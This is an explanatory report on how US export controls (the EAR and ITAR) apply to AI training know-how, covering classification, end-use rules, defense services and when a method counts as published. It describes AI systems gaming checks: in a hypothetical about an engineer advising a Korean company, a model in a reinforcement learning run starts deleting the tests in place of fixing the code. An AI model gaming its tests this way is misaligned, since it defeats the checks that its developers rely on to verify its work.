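# Export-Control Exclusions for Published Information and Fundamental Research in AI Training Know-How

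## How can knowledge be an export under United States law?

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or information may leave the country. The United States applies them to knowledge as well as to physical things. An engineer who emails a design to a colleague in another country has made an export. Explaining the design in person to a foreign colleague in California can also be an export. Usually, neither requires a licence.

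Two sets of federal regulations matter most. The first is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The EAR cover more than "dual-use" items, although people often describe them that way. Dual-use items have civil uses as well as military, terrorism or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses. According to the EAR's introductory part, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the regulations also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones that do not warrant control under the other, stricter set of regulations.

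That stricter regime is the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the ITAR under the Arms Export Control Act, according to the department's 2022 rule reorganising the regime's definitions, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*. The ITAR cover weapons and other military items on the U.S. Munitions List, related technical data, and help given to foreigners in making or using those items. The State Department decides what belongs on the list, with the Defense Department's agreement. Under the regulation's text, reproduced in Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 120*, a buyer's intended use does not by itself put an article on the list or take it off, so a missile part sold to a civilian customer is still covered.

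Most AI training methods therefore fall under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction. A general method for training a language model has no particular link to a listed weapon, but training code written for a missile's guidance system very likely does. The State Department may also extend its jurisdiction to a new article or service that provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage". A company unsure which department has jurisdiction can ask the Directorate for a ruling. Other agencies cover narrower areas, such as the Energy Department for certain nuclear technology and the Treasury for sanctions.

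### What counts as technology, and what counts as an export

The EAR apply to "items", which include commodities, software and technology. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines a commodity as any article, material or supply other than software and technology, and software as a collection of one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". Knowledge can qualify as technology, which is the information someone needs to develop, produce, use, install, operate, maintain, repair or refurbish an item. This information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a table of settings, a conversation, or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine.

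The definition of technology covers only information necessary for making or running something, so an essay on the economics of AI is not technology. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* places information that is not technology outside the EAR, except for the separate rules on foreign boycotts. But software is itself an item, and the program that trains or runs an AI model is software. Information that an engineer needs to develop such a program easily fits the definition.

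The ITAR counterpart is "technical data", defined in eCFR's *Technical data*, part of the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulations. It covers information required for the design, development, production, operation, repair or modification of defense articles, among other listed activities. It also covers software directly related to those articles, certain classified information, and information under an invention secrecy order. It excludes information in the public domain and general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

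Under the BIS definition, an "export" includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner, so emailing a file abroad, uploading it to a foreign server and carrying it out of the country on a laptop all qualify. It also includes releasing technology or source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form that a machine runs. Release can happen through inspection or a spoken or written exchange. The EAR cover items of US origin wherever they are, so obligations continue after an item leaves the country. Moving an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another is a "reexport".

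Sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if end-to-end encryption of a sufficient standard protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. A company can therefore move its own files between its offices with less worry about export controls, but it cannot use encryption to hand the contents to a foreign reader. Sharing a password or decryption key, knowing that this will release the contents without a required authorisation, needs the same authorisation as sharing the contents themselves.

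### The order of questions

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lays out 29 numbered steps for an exporter. For a piece of information leaving the United States, a lawyer can compress most of them into four questions, and the order matters:

1. Is the information subject to the EAR at all?
2. Is it on the Commerce Control List?
3. Does this destination, user or use require a licence?
4. If it does, does a licence exception apply?

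To answer the first question, the lawyer checks whether another agency has exclusive control of the item, as under the ITAR, and then whether an exclusion applies. The exclusions relevant to knowledge cover information and software that are published or arise from fundamental research. They also cover teaching in catalogue courses at academic institutions, material in patents and open patent applications, certain work on technical standards, and non-proprietary system descriptions. If an exclusion applies, the exporter has no obligations under the EAR, with one qualification discussed below.

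The second question is how the item is classified. The Commerce Control List has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, each with five groups, lettered A to E. Each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which begins with its category and group. Category 4 is computers, group D is software and group E is technology, so the ECCN for an entry on computer technology begins with 4E. Exporters classify their own items. They may ask BIS for the right classification, and BIS must provide one, but a company that classifies an item incorrectly still needs any licence that the correct classification requires. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is designated EAR99. BIS calls this a "basket" category, and it includes a very large number of ordinary products.

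To answer the third question for a listed item, the exporter first consults a table. The ECCN gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and the exporter looks for an X where the column for that reason meets the row for the destination. EAR99 items skip this step, but for both kinds of item the exporter must also check whether the recipient is under an order denying export privileges, whether the end use or end user is prohibited, and whether the destination is under embargo. BIS can also send a single company an is-informed letter, which notifies it that a specified export now needs a licence. Even so, according to BIS, only a relatively small percentage of the exports and reexports subject to the EAR require a licence application.

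The exporter checks for licence exceptions last. An exception is a standing permission to make an export that would otherwise need a licence, if the exporter meets all its conditions. Exceptions mostly apply to licence requirements that come from the control list. No exception overrides a denial order, and an exception overrides an embargo only if it is specifically authorised for that purpose. If no exception applies, the exporter must get a licence or give up the export.

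An exclusion and a licence exception can look alike, since either one lets an engineer send a file without applying for anything, but in law they are far apart. Information under a licence exception remains regulated. The exporter has to satisfy the conditions, keep records for five years, and watch who receives the information and why. Excluded information never reaches the second question, so its classification is irrelevant and so is the table of countries. The point holds even for embargoes, because BIS's embargo provisions require no licence for published information. (The Treasury's sanctions are a separate body of law, and an exporter has to check them separately.)

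The qualification is General Prohibition Seven, which restricts what US persons may do in support of weapons of mass destruction and certain military-intelligence users. It applies to the person's conduct, whether or not the item involved is subject to the EAR. An American who sends a public paper to a foreign chemical weapons programme as part of helping it cannot rely on the fact that the paper is public.

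Part 734 of the EAR, which contains the exclusions, also states that it defines only how far the government has exercised its legal authority over exports through the EAR, not how far that authority extends. BIS has already narrowed the exclusions for some items. Some publicly available encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless it meets extra conditions, as do certain software and technology for producing firearms.

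The ITAR are structured similarly but are stricter by default. eCFR's *General Policies and Processes* requires anyone exporting a defense article to first obtain the Directorate's approval unless an exemption applies, and exemptions are generally unavailable for proscribed countries. The ITAR have no equivalent of EAR99, a category in which most exports need no licence. As under the EAR, however, public information is excluded from the start. eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* states that information in the public domain is not subject to the ITAR's controls, so exporting it requires no exemption.

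### The parts of AI training know-how

"AI training know-how" covers several different things and is not itself a legal category, so the four questions apply to each thing separately. Suppose a company fine-tunes an existing language model to repair faulty software, which means training it further on that narrower task. By the end, the company has produced at least six kinds of thing that a competitor abroad might want.

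One is a paper that describes the method in general terms, reports results and leaves a great deal out. Under the EAR, a paper is information, and it is technology to the extent that a reader needs it to develop or produce an item.

Another is the source code for the programs that load the model, feed it examples and adjust it. Source code is software, and BIS treats showing it to a foreign person much as it treats showing them technology.

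The training recipe is the full account of how the company trained the model, including the algorithm, the data, the settings and the order of the steps. For a task like this one, the recipe would probably include reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Reinforcement learning requires an environment for the model to practise in, which here might be a broken program with a set of tests. It also requires reward code, a short program that scores each attempt, for instance 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The recipe therefore contains both technology (the written description) and software (the reward code), though both may be stored in the same folder.

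A collection of public web pages and a set of solutions written by paid experts are both "training data", but they have little in common legally. Anyone could read the web pages before the company gathered them, whereas the experts' solutions are private, and a lawyer could argue that they are information necessary for developing the model.

Weights are the numbers the model has learned by the end of training. Anyone who has them and the model's architecture can run the model without repeating the training. They fit the definitions awkwardly because a long list of numbers is not obviously a program or information about how to make one. BIS expressly addressed them in its January 2025 diffusion rule, which it has since removed.

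The last kind of know-how is the advice of an experienced engineer, who knows which settings made the training collapse, which published tricks do not work, and what to try first when the scores stop rising. Much of this is never written down, but it can still be technology because the definition includes oral communications. The ITAR is stricter. Helping a foreign person to develop a defense article is a "defense service", and the definition in Lexaris covers such assistance separately from the transfer of technical data.

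### A fine-tuning script sent abroad

Suppose an engineer in Seattle emails the fine-tuning script, including its reward code, to a contractor in Warsaw. The email is a transmission out of the United States, so it is an export. Encrypting the email would not change this, because the contractor is meant to open and read the file.

The script is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies, because the engineer wrote it in the United States. Nothing connects it with a defense article. If it is an exact copy of a script that the company has already published, it is excluded and the analysis ends here. This example assumes that the script is private.

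Next, the company has to classify the script. It would naturally look in the software and technology groups of the computer category. If no entry on the list describes the script, it is EAR99, and the company does not need to check the table of countries.

The answer to the third question depends on the contractor. If the contractor is an ordinary Polish firm doing ordinary commercial work, the email can be sent without a licence. The embargo rules would apply if the recipient were in Iran, and even an EAR99 script could require a licence if the recipient were on the Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. Forwarding the file from the Polish contractor to a client in a third country is a reexport, and the same questions apply again.

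The fourth question arises only if the answer to the third is that a licence is required. If the script had matched a listed entry with an X against Poland, the company would now look for an exception whose conditions it could meet. The private EAR99 script going to the ordinary firm doesn't require a licence, so the company doesn't need an exception.

### Penalties

*Penalties*, the section of the U.S. Code on ECRA violations, sets a fine of up to $1 million for a person who wilfully breaks the rules and, for individuals, a prison term of up to 20 years. The same maximums apply to anyone who wilfully attempts, conspires to commit or aids a violation.

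Civil penalties do not depend on wilfulness. The statute sets the maximum per violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS adjusts the fixed sum for inflation, and its *Penalties* lists the adjusted figure as $374,474 as of 15 January 2025. An emailed script often has no price, in which case the fixed sum is the maximum, and several emails may count as several violations.

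Losing the right to export could hurt a company that depends on international business more than the fine would. BIS can issue a temporary denial order of up to 180 days, without first hearing the other side, to stop an imminent or ongoing violation, and it can renew the order. After certain criminal convictions, the Secretary of Commerce may deny export privileges for up to ten years. A denial order also bars other businesses from taking part with the denied person in an export transaction subject to the EAR. The ITAR set out their own violations and sanctions in part 127.

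## Is unpublished AI training know-how controlled at all?

No entry on the Commerce Control List describes a general method of training language models, which is why the private fine-tuning script in the Seattle engineer example could be treated as unlisted. While such a method stays private, it is subject to the EAR but classified as EAR99, so an American company can send it to most customers in most countries without a licence. The controls that do apply depend mainly on who receives the know-how, what they will do with it, and what help an American gives them.

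### The nearest entries on the control list

The first entries to check are 3E001 and 4E001, the main technology entries for electronics and computers. Entry 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing listed chips and the equipment and materials used to make them. Entry 4E001 covers technology for developing, producing or using listed computers and listed software.

Both entries depend on the General Technology Note, which is in a supplement to part 774, according to eCFR's page on the control list. Under the note, an entry covers only the technology "required" for a listed item, which the EAR define as the portion peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled performance or functions. BIS controls AI chips largely for their processing performance, so a circuit design that makes a chip fast enough to be listed is required technology. But a learning-rate schedule, which sets how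 strongly each training step changes the model, is not, because it doesn't affect the chip's speed.

A lawyer could object that training a model on a listed computer is a "use" of that computer, which 4E001 also covers. But the EAR define "use" in a control-list entry as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing, and BIS reads the definition as requiring all six. A training recipe deals with operation at most. (The general definition of technology joins similar activities with "or", so the recipe is still technology and still subject to the EAR.)

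Some other entries sound more relevant than they are. According to Base, a website with an unofficial copy of the list, the heading of 4D993 includes software "allowing the automatic generation of" source code, which might alarm a company with a coding model. But the detailed text limits that part to code generated from data collected by listed external sensors. Even if the entry did apply, the consequences would be small. The matching technology entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, according to Base's *ECCN 4E992*, and those require a licence for only a handful of destinations. Entry 4A004 lists "neural computers", but these are machines whose hardware can adjust its own connections, not ordinary chips running a neural network as software.

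Training know-how can still come under an entry if its purpose is to produce something listed. Entry 4E001 also covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which evades monitoring or defeats a computer's defences to extract data or change how a program runs. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed to generate such programs. If a company trains a model specifically to write intrusion software, with reward code that gives a point for each successful break-in, its recipe is much harder to classify as EAR99 than the recipe for a general coding model. The drafters had conventional hacking tools in mind, so it is uncertain how far these entries extend to a model. The entries also exclude some work on disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

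On 19 November 2026, a BIS rule removed 4E091, the short-lived entry for model weights, from the list. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, includes no new entry for training methods among the rule's main changes. The rule does extend licence requirements for advanced chips, and for related software and technology, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Design information for an advanced AI chip therefore needs a licence for more countries than before, but this change does not cover methods for training a model on that chip.

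### The law on emerging technologies

Congress has given the executive branch a way to add AI methods to the list. Section 4817 of title 50, part of ECRA, requires several agencies to identify, on a continuing basis, "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already covered by other controls. The public must have a chance to comment, and the agencies must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) treats these three considerations as the test for any control on AI.

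Once the agencies identify a technology, the Commerce Department must control it. With limited exceptions, the department must require a licence at least for countries under a US embargo. An arms embargo counts, so the requirement would include China.

BIS began publicly in November 2018 by requesting comment on fourteen broad categories of technology, including artificial intelligence and machine learning. The examples in that category included neural networks, natural language processing and reinforcement learning. If BIS had added those examples to the control list, the software-repair recipe described earlier could well have needed a licence for China. BIS also wrote that it was not seeking to expand its jurisdiction to technologies outside the EAR, such as fundamental research, so even the broadest version of the exercise concerned know-how that was still private.

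Very little of the AI category became law. In January 2020 BIS listed one kind of AI software, under the code 0D521. The software had to be specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network often used on images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds automatically. It also had to have four features:

- a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples
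- a step that standardises the scale, colour and rotation of the positive examples
- training of the network to detect the object from those examples
- use of the trained network to find the object in new imagery by matching rotational patterns

The entry did not cover a program missing even one of these features, such as the same training code run from a command line without the graphical interface. BIS required a licence for every destination except Canada. It used a series of temporary entries for items it has not yet placed elsewhere on the list, and later renewed the control. The entry covered only software, not an engineer's explanation of how to train such a network.

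Cremean describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow and aimed at niche, closed-weight systems. She argues that agencies have held back because many software controls would not work. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives her argument some support. In it, BIS observed that basic model architectures and supporting code are often publicly documented or open to reverse engineering, and it chose to control chips and weights instead. The argument is less convincing for a recipe that a company has kept secret, because a licence requirement could at least stop the company from selling it.

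### Controls that depend on the recipient and the use

Many of the end-use and end-user rules in part 744 of the EAR cover EAR99 items. Three sections restrict exports for nuclear, missile, and chemical or biological weapons activities, according to BIS's introduction to the part. A company therefore needs a licence to send its private training recipe to a laboratory it knows is designing nerve agents.

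These rules depend on "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that someone ignored known facts or deliberately avoided learning them, so an exporter who decides not to ask an obvious question may be treated as knowing the answer.

Section 744.21 treats military users differently depending on the country. For ordinary military users in China, it covers only the items in a particular supplement, which lists them by ECCN. An EAR99 recipe has no ECCN, so this section would not stop a company from sending a general training recipe to a logistics unit of the Chinese army, although the Entity List might. For military users in Russia and Belarus, the section covers every item subject to the EAR.

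Section 744.22, the stricter rule, covers military intelligence. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines a "military-intelligence end user" as any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, and lists China's Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department as an example. The rule also covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Russia, Venezuela and the countries in the EAR's two groups for embargoed states and state sponsors of terrorism. Anyone who knows that an item subject to the EAR is going to such an end user needs a licence, whatever the item's classification, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

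BIS can also use an is-informed letter to impose the requirement on a company that knows of no such user, if BIS sees an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence. An EAR99 recipe can therefore require a license for one company while its competitors can still export theirs without one. The government relied on this section and section 4817 in its June 2026 order against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

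The November 2026 rule added the newest end-use control, section 744.24, which requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that the exporter knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS explained in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it wants to keep such companies from using US chips to train advanced models. The section restricts the computing power for a training run but does not control the training method.

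### When the help itself needs a licence

Section 744.6 details General Prohibition Seven, which restricts what U.S. persons do even when no item subject to the EAR is involved. U.S. persons include citizens and permanent residents anywhere, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. As BIS noted when it expanded the section in 2021, ECRA directs the President to control U.S. persons' activities connected with weapons of mass destruction and foreign military-intelligence services.

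eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* bars US persons from providing "support" for the listed weapons activities or military-intelligence users without a licence. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit them. An American who spends a week improving a foreign weapons laboratory's training runs is performing a service, even if they use only published papers.

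The section mentions the exclusions for published information and fundamental research only in a separate set of restrictions on helping advanced chip production, mainly in China. Those restrictions do not cover information that part 734 excludes from the EAR. The section states no such exception for weapons or military intelligence. Its definition of support also covers shipping items between foreign countries even when the items are not subject to the EAR, so the text gives a lawyer little basis for arguing that merely repeating public information should never count as a service.

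In July 2024, BIS proposed extending the section to cover support for certain military users, military production and intelligence users more generally (*End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*). The text in force in August 2026 did not include the change.

BIS applied these rules to AI training in a policy statement of 13 May 2025, *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). The statement describes three activities that may require a licence:

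- supplying advanced chips to a party, such as a cloud provider, that will use them to train models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country
- transferring chips already abroad to someone who will train models for those companies
- support by a US person for such training, including work under any contract, service or employment

Only the third activity covers know-how. The introductory sentence limits all three activities to cases where there is "knowledge" that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence use or user. Without that limit, the third would seem to forbid an American from helping any Chinese company train any model. Helping a Chinese retailer train a shopping assistant, for example, is outside the statement unless the helper has reason to think the model will serve one of those uses or users.

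Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out that the statement is guidance and creates no new regulation, but the firm expects it to raise the standard of due diligence. After May 2025, an American adviser will find it harder to claim that nobody considered AI training a possible form of military support. BIS also warned that it may add foreign parties to the Entity List for training such models, even if they have not violated the EAR.

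### Technical assistance with encryption

BIS has long treated help with encryption as a possible export of technology. It used to have a separate rule on technical assistance by US persons with encryption products. *Encryption Simplification* (2008) removed that rule because BIS thought its technology controls already covered such assistance.

Under a note to 5E002, the entry for encryption technology, someone who gives technical assistance that draws on US technology is releasing that technology. If the person intends to help develop or produce certain listed encryption products, the assistance may need authorisation even when the encryption algorithm is in the public domain.

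The reasoning suits AI training well. Anyone can read a published encryption algorithm, but an experienced engineer also knows how to implement it without leaking the key. A published reinforcement learning algorithm likewise leaves out much of what an engineer knows about why runs fail. But the legal result is different because the note applies to help with *listed* encryption products. An ordinary language model is not a listed product, so the engineer's unpublished advice on training one is EAR99 technology. BIS would need to add a new entry to treat that advice like help with encryption.

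### Defense services under the ITAR

Defense services include helping a foreign person develop, test, modify or use a defense article, whether in the United States or abroad. Military training of foreign units and forces, including military advice, is also a defense service. Section 124.1 of the ITAR requires approval for assistance with defense articles even if all the information the American relies on is in the public domain.

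An engineer who helps a foreign manufacturer train the target-recognition model in a guided missile needs the State Department's approval, even if she uses only textbook methods. If she helps the same manufacturer train a customer service chatbot, the ordinary EAR analysis applies, because the manufacturer's military business does not make the chatbot a defense article.

The ITAR rule has no list of hostile countries comparable to the one in section 744.6. Helping with a British missile therefore also requires approval unless an exemption applies, although the State Department is far more likely to approve that than help with a Chinese one. If an activity needs a State Department licence, section 744.6 does not require a second licence from BIS.

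### An engineer advises a foreign company

Suppose a Korean software company hires an American engineer to fix a reinforcement learning run. The company is training a model to repair faulty programs, but after two days the model has started deleting the tests instead of fixing the code. The engineer tells the company to hide some of the tests, change the reward and lower the learning rate. Some of her advice comes from published papers, and some from unpublished work for an American client who has allowed her to use it.

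The unpublished part is technology that matches no control-list entry, so it is EAR99. Explaining it to the Korean staff is an export, but the engineer needs no licence if the company is an ordinary business. The published part is outside the EAR, and nothing about the project suggests support for weapons or military intelligence.

Putting the tools on a server changes little. BIS has historically held that letting foreigners use software on a US server is not an export if they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If the engineer also explains her unpublished methods on a call, the explanation is still an export of technology, but it needs no licence here for the same reason as before.

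The classification would be the same for an ordinary company in Shanghai, which may surprise people who assume that the United States already forbids Americans to teach Chinese companies how to train AI. The engineer would need to check the client more carefully, because it might be on the Entity List. The restrictions may soon also apply to a client that is merely owned by a listed company. BIS wrote a rule extending them to certain affiliates of listed companies, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027.

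The engineer also has to pay attention to what the client asks for. She can no longer treat the work as ordinary commercial advice if the programs to repair turn out to be missile control software, or if the client refuses to name the customer and that customer appears to be an army intelligence unit.

### The same advice to a military-intelligence body

Now suppose the client is the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, and the model, advice and fee are the same. If the engineer shares unpublished technology, section 744.22 requires a licence even though the technology is EAR99.

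If she used only published papers, section 744.22 would have no item to apply to, but section 744.6 would still cover her work because she would be performing a service that she knows may benefit a military-intelligence user. Supporting that user is enough, even if the model only repairs software and has no military function. BIS would review her license application with a presumption of denial.

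If the work counts as help with a defense article or as military training, the State Department has jurisdiction instead. Its general policy is to deny licences for China, so the engineer would be no more likely to get one.

The engineer could, however, give the same software-repair advice to the intelligence branch of the French army without a licence from BIS, unless another restriction applied, because France is not among the countries in sections 744.22 and 744.6. She would still have to check whether the work was a defense service.

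## When is a training method "published"?

Once a company publishes a training method, the EAR mostly stop applying to it. The EAR require the company to check who receives a private EAR99 method, but not who receives a published one. General Prohibition Seven still limits the help that Americans may give to weapons programmes and military intelligence.

In BIS's text of part 734, section 734.3(b)(3) puts published "information and software" outside the EAR, and section 734.7 defines "published". Neither provision covers physical goods, so an AI chip remains subject to the EAR even if its maker posts the complete design online.

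According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* (text as of August 2026), unclassified technology or software is published once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". "Unclassified" refers to the government's formal system of secrecy, so a company's own "confidential" stamp doesn't make a document classified. The public must also be able to get the material, and anyone who gets it must be free to pass it on.

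Copyright does not count as a restriction on passing material on, as BIS explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule that gave the definition of "published" its present structure. If it did, hardly any book sold in a shop would count as published. Property rights in the physical copy don't count as a restriction either.

In an answer about patents in its FAQs of the same title (2016), BIS gave a practical reason for not controlling public information. Anyone can take the information from the public record and pass it on, so an export control could not restrict access to it.

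### The routes to publication

Section 734.7 lists five ways to publish. The words "such as" introduce the list, so material that reaches the public in some other way can still meet the general test.

Subscription materials, including paywalled journals, count as published if anyone who wants them can obtain or buy them. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities, reproduces a version of the older definition that capped the price at the cost of reproduction and distribution. BIS described its 2016 definition as having the same scope as the old one, but the text no longer includes that price limit.

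Information is published if it is available in a library or other collection that is open to the public, and BIS counts university libraries. A library can check bags or control entry for security and still count as open to the public. But according to BIS's FAQs, a doctoral thesis is unpublished if it is not readily available in the university library, even if the university holds a copy elsewhere.

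Presenting a training method at a conference, meeting, seminar or trade show publishes it if the interested public can generally attend and distribution is unlimited. Under BIS's reading, a conference can count as open even if attendance is by invitation, provided that all technically qualified people are eligible and the organisers choose among them by scientific competence or take the first to apply. The conference can be held abroad, and the organisers can forbid recordings, but they must let attendees take notes. An AI company therefore does not publish its training methods by explaining them at a workshop where note-taking is forbidden.

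A company that teaches a proprietary class on reinforcement learning cannot use the separate exclusion for university teaching, because it is not an academic institution. Its class might still count as an open seminar if every interested and technically qualified person can attend and the fee is reasonably related to the cost of holding the event, not including the cost of developing the methods.

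Public posting is the most important route for AI. It covers unlimited distribution "in any form", including on websites available to the public, and does not require a journal, editor or peer reviewer.

The last route covers material that is not public yet. An author who intends the information to become public if it is accepted can send a manuscript, dataset, formula, algorithm or other "representation of knowledge" to co-authors, editors or reviewers, at home or abroad, or to the organisers of an open conference. BIS added researchers conducting fundamental research to the list of recipients in 2016. An American can therefore send a draft training paper to a reviewer in Beijing without first asking whether the method needs a licence. A technical appendix that the author plans to keep private is not exempt, even if it is sent in the same email.

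### Does posting need permission?

Suppose a company owns production technology for advanced chips that it would need a licence to export to China. Without asking BIS for authorization, it posts the technology on a public website, where engineers in China can read it.

The EAR appears to allow a company to free controlled technology by publishing it. One commenter noted this while BIS was rewriting the definition of "published". Another called internet posting a "loophole", since the website might be obscure and the definition set no minimum time for the material to stay up. A third warned of intentional abuse. BIS added neither a minimum time nor an approval step, and confirmed in its reply that technology or software published under section 734.7 is not subject to the EAR.

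The technology is still controlled just before it is uploaded. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) excluded items that "are already published or will be published", but the current text excludes only those that "are published", so a prosecutor could argue that the upload is itself a controlled export. However, BIS wrote in its guidance for the new definition that the EAR do not cover "technology that is made public by the transaction in question". It also told a researcher at a government-owned centre that sharing work outside the fundamental research exclusion would require a licence or an exception, "except to publish or otherwise make the information public".

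A company may publish its chip technology without a licence, but it needs one to share the unpublished technology privately with an engineer in Shanghai. If it emails her the file on Monday and posts it publicly on Tuesday, the Monday email is still an unlicensed export unless it was a genuine submission for publication.

FAQs are guidance, so BIS could change its reading more easily than it could change a regulation. Other laws also still apply, and the company may have promised a customer or a government sponsor to keep the technology secret. In BIS's example, a scientist presents a paper at an open conference in breach of an agreement with a federal sponsor. Releasing the paper does not violate the EAR, but the sponsor can still enforce the agreement.

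It is less clear whether a private training recipe counts as published if an employee steals it and posts it online. A commenter on BIS's 2015 draft of the definition noted that it did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and said that other laws and regulations deal with such cases, but it did not explain whether the stolen information then counts as published. The wording favours the view that it does, because the test is whether the public can obtain the information, with no condition about who supplied it. A company that finds a competitor's controlled design online would still be unwise to rely on that reading. BIS was clearer that when someone uses a stolen password to take technology from a database, the thief, not the victim, causes the release.

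### The State Department's "public domain"

The ITAR instead call published information "public domain". The term also covers information available through subscriptions, libraries and open conferences, but general public release in any form qualifies only after the responsible government agency approves it. In the State Department's view, an engineer must therefore get permission before posting missile guidance code.

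The State Department tried to make this explicit in a proposed rule, *International Traffic in Arms* (2015). The rule would have replaced the list of routes with a general test close to the one in the EAR and named public websites as a means of publication. It would also have required anyone putting technical data into the public domain to first get approval from the State Department, the Defense Department's Office of Security Review, or a government contracting authority or other official with the power to give it. The department wrote that these requirements were "not new" and that it was only stating existing law more plainly.

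Under the proposal, technical data posted without approval would have remained technical data. Someone who shared the guidance code without knowing that the original posting was unauthorised would not have committed a violation, but sharing it again after the government told her would have been one. Material could have stayed under control for anyone who had received such a notice, even if thousands of people had already downloaded it.

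The proposal would not have required approval for information from fundamental research, general principles commonly taught in schools, or the contents of patents, because none of these would have counted as technical data.

Export Law Blog described the approval requirement as "an exception that eats up the entire definition". BIS's own proposal contained nothing similar, but BIS still received thirty comments opposing the requirement, which it set aside as complaints about the ITAR. The State Department did not adopt the new definition in 2016 and planned to return to it in a separate proposal. That decision did not withdraw the requirement, because the department had said that the duty to seek approval already existed.

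A company can therefore rely on the EAR's definition when it posts its recipe for a general coding model, but probably not when it posts its recipe for a guided missile's target-recognition model.

### Encryption software and gun files

Section 734.7 itself has two exceptions, in which material on a public website can remain subject to the EAR.

Paragraph (b) concerns encryption software classified under 5D002, a control-list entry for which exports generally need a licence to every destination except Canada, unless a licence exception applies. Section 742.15(b) releases most of the software that paragraph (b) covers. According to the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, encryption source code is outside the EAR if it is publicly available and uses standard, publicly available cryptography. If the cryptography is non-standard, the publisher must also send an email notification.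 Object code is outside the EAR if it is publicly available and the matching source code meets the same conditions.

The notification is a modest burden. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* requires the publisher to email BIS and a second government address with either the internet location of the code or a copy of it. A publisher who gave the location must write again if the code moves, but not when the code changes. A publisher who sent a copy must send a new one whenever the cryptographic functions change. The publisher does not have to wait for a reply.

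BIS explains in the same section that it treats encryption software separately because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not because of any ideas the software may express. People abroad could use that capacity to keep secrets from American intelligence and law enforcement. The distinction between working software and ideas also explains why, under a note to section 734.3, a printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR but the same code on a disk can be. A computer can run the code from the disk without anyone typing it in.

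Paragraph (c) concerns files for making firearms. It applies only if three conditions are met:

- the software or technology is for producing a firearm, or a frame or receiver, under one of four control-list entries
- someone has made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format, such as AMF (a 3D-printing format) or G-code (instructions for machine tools)
- the file is ready to go into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment to produce the part or the gun

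An essay on gunsmithing does not meet these conditions, and neither does a drawing that someone would first have to convert into machine instructions.

The definition in the 2018 Code of Federal Regulations includes only the encryption exception. BIS added the firearm exception in January 2020, when the Commerce Department was taking over export controls on many firearms from the State Department. Without it, anyone could have ended the control on a printable gun file under the ordinary EAR test by posting the file. The wording suggests that BIS was worried about files that would let someone abroad make a gun with little skill.

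In both exceptions, BIS kept control of something a machine can use directly, and both have led to lawsuits over the freedom to publish. Machines can also use model weights and training scripts directly, but neither exception mentions them, so the rules treat a published script for training a language model like a published essay on the subject.

### One release, item by item

The company in the earlier example, which fine-tuned a model to repair faulty software, now announces the model with a paper, code and weights. It will share its reward model (a second model that scores the first one's answers) on request. It keeps its training environments private, and its engineers offer to talk to researchers who want to reproduce the work. None of this involves a defense article.

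The company posts the paper on arXiv, a research archive that anyone can read for free. This public posting makes the paper published. Drafts sent to foreign co-authors beforehand were also outside the EAR, as long as the company intended to make their contents public. The exclusion covers only what the paper contains, so if the authors wrote that they "tuned the learning rate carefully" without giving the number, the number is still private.

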